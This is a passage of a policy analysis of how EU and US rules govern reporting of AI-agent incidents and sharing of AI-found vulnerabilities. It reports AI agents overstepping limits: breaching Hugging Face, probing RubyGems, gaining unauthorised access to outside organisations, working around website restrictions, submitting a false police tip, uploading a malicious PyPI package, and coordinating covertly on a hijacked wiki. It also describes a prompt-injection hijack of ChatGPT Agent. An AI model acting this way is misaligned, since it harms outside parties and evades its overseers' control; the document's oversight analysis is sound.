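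The reporting duty in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act did not yet apply in July. If the same breach happened today, the duty would fall on the manufacturer of any product whose flaw the agents had used. That manufacturer would have to decide whether an AI agent without a malicious operator counts as a "malicious actor", a phrase lawmakers wrote with human attackers in mind. The manufacturer would be wise to report anyway, because criminals could soon use the same flaw.

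None of these duties requires a company whose agent has entered somebody else's system to tell the owner. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act provide for informing a company's own customers and users, and the AI Act for informing the authorities. OpenAI did work with Hugging Face, but the law did not guarantee that it would. If the AI Office learns of such an intrusion first, nothing in Article 55 obliges it to alert the victim's CSIRT. Adding the affected organisation and its CSIRT as recipients of incident reports would help victims more than shortening the reporting deadline.

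### Two incidents with less obvious harm

The Hugging Face breach looked like an ordinary cyberattack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI handled it under a conventional security procedure. Two other cases were harder to classify.

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software components. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) made the case public in September, after independent researchers described it. The researchers concluded the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm an attempted exploit.

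A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the rules, but if OpenAI's version is right, it is doubtful that the event was serious enough to require a report. If the researchers are right, the five-day reporting category is more plausible, although the Code requires a serious breach and the researchers described an attempt.

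In the second case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki for two months to leave messages for one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found the posts. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody had stolen anything and there was no measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the fifteen-day limit clearly applied.

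News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report on the wiki but refused to say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Without a dated document from OpenAI or the Commission, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed on time, late or not at all.

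OpenAI argued that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. It was working on one with several government agencies (Euronews, 2026). On 16 September the company published its framework, an internal procedure for reporting such cases faster, and disclosed further incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough and wanted legislators to extend existing transparency laws (Fortune, 2026).

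OpenAI has a point about the standard, because a rule requiring a report each time an agent did something unexpected would overwhelm the AI Office with trivial cases. But the wiki activity lasted two months on somebody else's site, and the agents were coordinating without permission. An authority trying to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face would want to know about that. A reporting threshold could depend on what the agents did, such as using an outside system without permission, as well as on the damage.

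The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes a similar failure before the July breach, in which an unrelated outage exposed the agents' coordination after roughly two months. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report months after the event and still meet a five-day deadline.

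### Anthropic's incidents

Also in the summer, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had discussed the incident with Anthropic by 1 August. Because Anthropic had signed the Code, the five-day limit was the natural one to apply if the breaches were serious. Talks with officials do not amount to a formal report under Article 55, however, and it is unclear from public accounts of the talks whether Anthropic filed one.

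On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

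In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police heard about it about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic does not appear to have broken any EU duty by waiting. The tip caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and submitting a form is not normally a cybersecurity breach. The police were not a customer entitled to a warning under NIS2. Even a clear duty to inform the AI Office in Brussels would not have helped detectives in Philadelphia. Under these four laws, Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary.

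The police's complaint was still reasonable. A false lead can waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and only Anthropic could tell them that a model had written it. The two-month delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to report it. Faster reporting would shorten only the second part. To shorten the first, a developer needs to check, soon after each test, what its agents have sent to outside websites.

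The cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites are closer to the five-day category. Whether any of them qualified depends on the restriction and on what Claude accessed. Ignoring a request not to use automated tools is much less serious than getting past a password. A regulator would have to examine each case, because Anthropic's overall description of the impact as minimal is not enough to determine whether a particular case qualified.

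### The research exemption

A company could argue that the AI Act did not apply to these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank cep, believes this probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the reporting rules. The tests were internal, the main model was unreleased, and in his reading Article 55(1)(c) binds only providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers carry out their most demanding tests before release.

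Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that several lawyers made similar objections when the Commission began asking questions in October. The argument has a sensible purpose. Developers need to be able to test dangerous abilities before release, and lawmakers did not want the whole Act to apply to every experiment.

However, the Article 2(8) exemption is clearly weak in the Hugging Face case, because it concerns models that have not yet reached the market, and the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that the model's provider already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. A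 case in which every model involved was unreleased would be harder.

The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. The Commission's 2025 guidelines likewise treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. An unreleased model that OpenAI had built from the same pre-training run as a released one might therefore count as a version of a model already on the market. The Commission's view also has support in the AI Act. Under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to evaluate these models before first release, and it would be odd to require those evaluations but ignore the risks they create.

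That reasoning works best for a model that the company eventually sells. It is unclear when a provider's duties begin if a developer uses a model only in its own laboratory and never places it on the market. OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the breach as an internal research model that it never released. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide the question.

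The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The agents on Hugging Face's servers were arguably in the real world, but OpenAI had not planned a trial there. This limit on the exemption could matter more for Anthropic's evaluations with live internet access, because the company had chosen to connect the model to real websites, but it would apply only if Anthropic was testing the system for its intended purpose.

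Experts disagree. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, which makes it hard to interpret when applied to unreleased models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks staff, expertise and political backing.

The consequences would extend beyond the largest companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who fall outside the exemptions must follow the Act even if they work outside the EU. Küsters suggests a narrower remedy, in which the Commission would use guidance, the Code or a dedicated channel to explain how providers should report serious incidents from tests before release. This would cover experiments that affect somebody else's systems, but not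 ordinary ones. He compares it with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

### The Commission's questions

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given it documents voluntarily, but it found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of customers' use of models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot leave.

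In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests officials did not believe the existing reports gave a complete count.

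Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Its sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

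The Commission could avoid part of the dispute about reporting by building its case on risk assessment. It could argue that a provider with models on the EU market failed to control foreseeable risks, whether or not a particular intrusion met the definition of a serious incident. The companies could still invoke Article 2(8) for the unreleased models. But the requests have already changed what the companies must disclose, because the Commission can fine them for supplying incomplete information. It had no such power over the documents they volunteered in the summer.

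## The EU's plan for access to advanced AI models and their security findings

The Commission can fine an AI developer for giving incomplete answers about an incident, but it has no comparable way to make the developer let a hospital or a CSIRT use its best model to look for flaws. It hopes to arrange such access by agreement. It published its proposals in the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, nine days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

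The plan has no legal force. Henna Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would come with it and that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record. The table shows the five measures that would do most to help developers, agencies and the people who fix software share models or security findings.

| Measure | Who would give what to whom | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
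|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for structured access | Developers give European organisations access to restricted models, and early notice of access programmes | End of 2026 | No published version known |
| Secure testing platform | Organisations test models for defence; ENISA combines the results | End of 2026 | Unclear whether it has opened |
| EU evaluation capacity | Developers give evaluators access to models; evaluators give them findings on risks | 2027 | Not yet due |
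| Better vulnerability management | Finders and manufacturers send reports to CSIRTs and ENISA through improved systems | Work to begin in the third quarter of 2026 | Reporting platform in use since September; changes for AI unclear |
| Open-source campaign | Sponsors give maintainers staff, AI models or tools | First pilot by the end of 2026 | Unclear whether it has started |

### Structured access and the Blueprint

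Some AI companies hold back models that are unusually good at hacking and offer them first to organisations they trust, a practice called structured access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives about 200 organisations access to Mythos, a model that excels at finding vulnerabilities, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI describes a similar programme in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Defenders with early access can repair their systems before criminals have an equally capable model.

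The Commission's complaint is that companies often don't explain how they choose these organisations. A European power company may not know whether it qualifies or whom to ask. The Blueprint, which the Commission is writing with ENISA, is supposed to provide:

- eligibility criteria for different types of organisation, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers;
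- security criteria, so that giving these organisations access does not create undue risk;
- a faster procedure for granting access, with early notice from developers about planned programmes and a way for organisations with access to share what they learn;
- emergency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

The Commission has not specified what the organisations would share with each other. Advice on getting good results from a model is fairly harmless. A shared list of unpatched vulnerabilities would be much more useful to a CSIRT, but also to anyone who stole it. The Blueprint will need separate rules for these two kinds of information.

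The Blueprint adds no obligations, but developers may still have a reason to follow it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions releasing a model in stages as one way to reduce risk, and the Commission wants the Blueprint to identify measures that support the Code. A company could therefore cite the Blueprint when explaining to the AI Office how it had limited the misuse of a dangerous model.

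Structured access almost reverses the roles in a regulatory sandbox, where a company asks an authority for admission. Here, an agency asks the company for access to a model and has to show that it can be trusted with it. The agency then uses the model for defence, or tests how well it would work for defence. Nobody is preparing a product for approval, so there is no exit report and no protection from fines under Article 57.

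The hospital triage assistant's developer learned about a flaw in its own product, whereas an agency using Mythos will mostly learn about flaws in software made by companies unconnected to Anthropic. Those companies have not agreed to any plan with the agency, so it has to contact them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the terms of access must allow this. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic now lets Glasswing partners share findings with security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers outside the programme.

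### The secure testing platform

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are responsible for the testing platform. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to test how well AI models detect attacks, find vulnerabilities or help to repair them. It will include cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real networks. A hospital group could let a model search a copy of its network for flaws without risk of interrupting patient care.

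The hospital group would use its own tools and model access key, and pay its own costs. ENISA would decide who could use the platform and would combine the results. ENISA might learn, for example, that a model finds real flaws but proposes repairs that stop medical equipment from working, and could then warn other hospitals. Companies that contribute existing cyber ranges may also receive combined results, subject to confidentiality rules.

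Participants need their own keys, so an organisation that a developer has refused to admit could test only openly available models on the platform. To test a restricted model, it would first have to get access through the Blueprint or direct negotiation.

The Commission also hasn't said who must tell a software maker about a flaw that a participant discovers. Participants are responsible for their own testing methods, so the task probably falls to them. Combined results won't help the maker much, because it needs to know the affected version and how to reproduce the problem. The platform's confidentiality rules should therefore allow, and preferably require, participants to report flaws immediately.

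Accounts differ on when the testing platform is due. The plan's list of key actions gives the fourth quarter of 2026, and in September Techzine still reported the end of 2026. The confusion probably comes from the European Commission's factsheet, which puts "2027" next to both the testing platform and the evaluation capacity. In the plan itself, 2027 applies only to the evaluation capacity.

### Evaluation before release

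The platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act. The Commission wants a separate European organisation or group of organisations to examine the risks of the most advanced models and the measures developers take against them. It will invite applications to set up this "evaluation capacity", which must cover cybersecurity and may cover other areas such as biotechnology. The Commission expects the work to begin in 2027, according to its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

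Most leading independent evaluators are based outside the EU. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to have independent experts evaluate their models and to give the AI Office those experts' available reports. The Commission plans to propose criteria for choosing these evaluators. A developer could then hire the new European body or keep using a qualified evaluator elsewhere. The European body's approval would not certify that a model complied with the Act.

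Security findings would thus go from the evaluators to the developer and then to the AI Office. The Commission also expects the evaluators to issue early warnings, but it has not specified who will receive them. If the evaluators discover that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, power companies need to know before the model is released. The contract for the evaluation capacity could require the evaluators to warn ENISA and the national CSIRTs, with enough detail for them to act but not enough to reproduce the attack.

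It is also unclear how much pre-release evaluation the law can compel. The Commission maintains that the AI Act requires it. Technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model reaches the market (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). The same disagreement affects reports of incidents during internal tests.

### Vulnerability reports and repairs

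The Commission wants ENISA to prepare two existing systems for AI-assisted discovery: the European vulnerability database and the single reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act. It also wants ENISA and the Member States to make it easier for European, national and global databases to exchange information. A CSIRT could then recognise when reports from different countries concern the same flaw, which would save much work as the number of reports grows.

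The plan proposes no specific technical changes to the reporting platform. It also does not change the duties in the Act, so developers can still choose whether to report flaws that nobody has exploited.

Member States are supposed to update their national policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure to deal with attackers who use AI. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which their authorities work together, should revise its guidance, and the EU should review the international standards behind these policies. The Commission does not suggest a replacement for the usual 90-day disclosure period. Choosing one will be difficult, because a shorter period leaves less time for attackers to find the flaw independently but also for volunteer maintainers to fix it.

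The open-source campaign may be the most useful part of the plan for these maintainers. ENISA would draw up a preliminary list of free software components that critical infrastructure relies on, and match their maintainers with voluntary sponsors. A sponsor could be a government, a manufacturer or another company, so an AI developer could provide engineers or model access along with its vulnerability reports. The Commission also intends to launch a competition by the end of 2026 to build an AI system that helps security teams repair flaws.

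The plan is much weaker on sharing threat intelligence. ENISA "should explore ways to assist cooperation with AI providers" on this, but the plan sets no deadline and doesn't describe what either side would send. Guidance is further along, since ENISA published its first recommendations on AI-powered threats the same day as the plan.

### Which European bodies have access

ENISA is the only EU body that the Commission has publicly confirmed is testing a restricted model. On 10 September 2026, spokesperson Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

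Anthropic limits ENISA to defensive use of Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1, and Techzine reports that Britain's AI Security Institute did not either. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed the exact configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it would otherwise perform well.

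In May, OpenAI planned to offer the EU's AI Office GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026). OpenAI also intended to make the Cyber model available to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities (Quartz, 2026) through a limited preview for vetted security teams. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office accepted the offer or which national agencies joined the preview. NATO, which is not an EU body, takes part in Project Glasswing.

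Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to reach an agreement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined to meet parliamentarians and ENISA representatives that month, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By June it had offered access, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Bertuzzi wrote in July that ENISA already had access, but the Commission's statements in September suggest that he meant the offer and that testing began later.

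ENISA got access to both companies' models by agreement, and it does not enforce Article 55 of the AI Act, although The Next Web presents its access as an early example of regulators examining models under that article. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. This power would help the AI Office check whether Anthropic had managed the risks of Mythos, but it would not obviously let ENISA use Mythos to search a hospital's software for flaws.

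Access to a model does not reveal everything its developer knows about it. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of software components, during a misconfigured evaluation. ENISA's own tests might never reveal that event. ENISA would need Anthropic's records, which a separate agreement or a reporting duty would have to cover.

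### Dependence on American companies

Critics quoted by Bertuzzi see the plan as a typical EU response that produces paperwork instead of solving a difficult problem. Bertuzzi himself finds little in it beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

Even a company willing to give access may be unable to do so, as happened in June. Days after Anthropic had agreed in principle to give ENISA access, the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Some early testers, among them the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version while ENISA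 had none (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations.

In its plan, the Commission warns that Europe could remain a user of AI systems that others "can suddenly switch off". Besides the Blueprint's emergency measures, it suggests that Member States could buy access jointly. Joint buying might get them better terms from a developer, but it would not have overridden the American order. Open models offer stronger protection, because nobody can remotely disable a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers. The Commission encourages their use but accepts that a small number of models still have the most advanced abilities.

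The EU's longer-term answer is to build European models. European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory with private companies, with initial funding of more than €1 billion, and it should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The Commission estimates in its plan that independent frontier AI would need hundreds of billions of euros of investment. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that the deeper dependency is on the infrastructure that models run on, and that too few European companies work at the frontier. The laboratory is therefore unlikely to end ENISA's reliance on American suppliers soon.

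The criticism that the plan is too timid is harder to judge. The EU could have proposed a law requiring developers to publish their criteria for early access and answer applications by a deadline. This would have addressed the lack of transparency the Commission complains about, but not export controls. OpenAI's quick delivery of GPT-6 Astra shows that voluntary access can work, but the long wait for Mythos shows that it depends heavily on the company and its government.

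More power for European authorities could also make developers less open. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have Britain's AI Security Institute evaluate their models, because it cannot regulate them. ENISA can't fine them either, but it works closely with the Commission, which can. The plan keeps the testing platform separate from evaluations under the AI Act, but no limited-use rule stops ENISA from passing what it learns to the AI Office. The Blueprint could state when ENISA may pass on this information, so developers would know the consequences before they hand over a model.

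## Arrangements in the United States, Britain and Asia

Governments outside the EU have mostly avoided this conflict by keeping cooperation voluntary. AI developers give security findings and early versions of their models to bodies that can't fine them, usually outside a regulatory sandbox. Some American states, Britain and Singapore run or plan sandboxes for AI products, but other authorities oversee them, and cybersecurity agencies rarely have a formal role.

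### Gold Eagle

The US government's main channel for software flaws found by AI is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability reports, discards duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House (2026) announced its launch six weeks later. The clearinghouse is also supposed to keep companies from needlessly searching the same software and to tell operators of critical infrastructure which fixes to make first.

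The Treasury hosts Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

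Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role. Security experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) still thought the Treasury was a poor choice. One of them, Katie Moussouris, runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. She argued that researchers and software makers have come to trust CISA and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) over decades, and that the Treasury has no such relationships.

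AI developers take part, including some that release open models, but Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that officials did not name them. Anthropic has said it would join, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How a finding reaches the software's maker

Suppose an AI developer's model finds the flaw in the free PDF component that the hiring program uses. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* shows what a report normally contains. It has fields for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs, what the attacker gains and how the finder discovered the flaw. The finder can also attach a demonstration of the attack and add comments that the center will not pass to the maker.

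Gold Eagle then checks whether the report is valid and whether it duplicates an earlier one. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), a report that meets the requirements for coordinated vulnerability disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, CISA's platform for handling such disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, hosts VINCE. The coordinators can use the case to discuss a repair and a publication date with the volunteers who maintain the PDF component and the companies whose products contain it.

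A finder can stay anonymous and still follow the case, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how much the finder can take part in the discussion. An AI developer would normally gain little from anonymity, since the maintainers may need the developer's help to reproduce the flaw.

Official accounts differ on how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. In July, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described the platform built with Carnegie Mellon as the clearinghouse's intake. In August, CISA presented Gold Eagle as an additional route for AI-enabled reports and told people to keep using VINCE for traditional ones.

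CISA has since replaced its part of the platform with VINCE-NT, which it scheduled for launch on 17 September 2026. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. The old portal still leads to CERT/CC, so a developer that follows the instructions from July could send its report there, and CISA would not act on it.

Validated findings are also supposed to go to federal agencies and infrastructure operators. A hospital that receives an early warning about the PDF component, for example, can block suspicious files until a fix is available. When Gold Eagle opened, its administrators were still building a system to distribute the findings without leaks.

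Gold Eagle cannot order the maintainers to fix anything, and reporting to it is voluntary. It also doesn't handle attacks already under way. Companies should keep reporting those through the existing incident channels, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

### What Gold Eagle has handled so far

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive vulnerabilities and rank them by priority, but gave no figures. As of early December, no public count of its reports, cases or repairs appears to exist. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris urged the government to measure repair rates and times before and after the launch, because otherwise nobody will know whether the scheme helped.

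The clearinghouse's biggest problem may be capacity. The executive order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Moussouris says CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

Even a fast clearinghouse depends on the people who write the patches. Moussouris pointed out that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic reported. Gold Eagle plans to help with patching, and a White House official told The Record that engineers from industry and government would work on patches together. If these engineers send the PDF component's maintainers a tested patch with the report, they will save the maintainers far more work than by verifying the report.

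Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He thinks private companies already do this work well and the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships instead. Three industry projects opened at around the same time: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Gold Eagle can only prevent duplicate searches among its own participants, and most people who find vulnerabilities will keep reporting them directly to the software's maker.

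Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects people to use the clearinghouse when they know a flaw needs national coordination, which seems the most sensible use for it. A finder can handle an ordinary bug in one program without help, but the PDF component may be part of hundreds of products, and the finder has no list of the water companies that use them. The government also knows which industries foreign hackers are currently attacking, so it can warn those industries first. But it can't tell every recipient to fix flaws in the same order, because a flaw that is urgent for a hospital may hardly matter to a bank.

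A central store of unrepaired flaws is a tempting target for attackers. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into a thousand software projects if one database held all their flaws. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about gathering details of AI models and cyber threats in federal systems. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting working demonstrations of a flaw once the maker has confirmed it.

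Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said the government had given little detail about the protection a company gets for reporting a flaw. Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

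### The AI-ISAC and the White House task force

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for news about attackers and attacks on AI systems. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would warn each other and brief the government, which could alert hospitals or power companies.

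There is no public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. The latest substantial news dates from February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and were still deciding how industry and government should share leadership. Industry has since set up more of its own schemes, which increases the risk of duplication.

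A developer that searches for the planned federal AI-ISAC may find a different organisation with the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised that organisation's launch in October 2025, four months before Andersen said the federal plan was still under discussion. A company should check who runs the organisation and who its members are before sending it anything confidential.

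In the meantime, existing ISACs have started working with AI developers. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The partners want to find out how AI can improve these governments' defences and response to threats, but the announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting weaknesses in its models.

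On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It has subcommittees for coordination with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement.

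The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). It also looked for ways to let infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It has not adopted any rules. A reporting standard would give American developers something closer to the EU's Code of Practice, which also began as a voluntary way to make a vague expectation precise.

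CISA has been absent from the public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. By contrast, an August report had urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. This would open a range of federal services to AI companies, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). For now, a developer has to deal with the Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA's disclosure platform and the White House's task force. CISA's playbook of January 2025 predates this year's arrangements.

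### Testing agreements with AI developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department but has no power to regulate. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models* (2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

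Developers can give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. If a public model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about whether it could have written one. With safeguards weakened or removed, CAISI can measure that ability directly. However, criminals would most like to steal this version, so its security at CAISI matters as much as the test results.

Findings also go back to the developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes such work, and OpenAI gave an example in September 2025. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Existing protections seemed to make the vulnerabilities harmless, but CAISI's testers then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker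 could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The case is a good argument for letting security specialists and AI specialists test a product together, because each weakness looked minor on its own, as with the hiring program's unnecessary access to the payroll. The case also shows how much faster a direct exchange can be than an exit report. But the exchange involved only one developer and one tester, and other companies learned the lesson only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

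Executive Order 14409 also asks officials to develop a classified test that identifies "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can volunteer to give the government 30 days to examine these models before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats this framework as separate from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. CAISI or the National Security Agency (NSA) might thus learn that a new model can break into industrial controllers, while the clearinghouse receives only the individual flaws the model has found.

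The Congressional Research Service says a major developer could decline to take part, the definition could be too narrow, or 30 days might not be long enough. Companies that take part could face searching questions about their training data, model design and the results of their own security tests. The 2024 agreements did not require the government to publish its findings, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the tests were thorough.

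The government also has much stronger powers than voluntary testing. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, sent Anthropic the export control order that took Mythos 5 offline in June. A developer may reasonably wonder whether showing the government a dangerous ability could lead to a similar order. It may still prefer to cooperate, since officials who understand a model's safeguards are less likely to overreact to news reports about the model.

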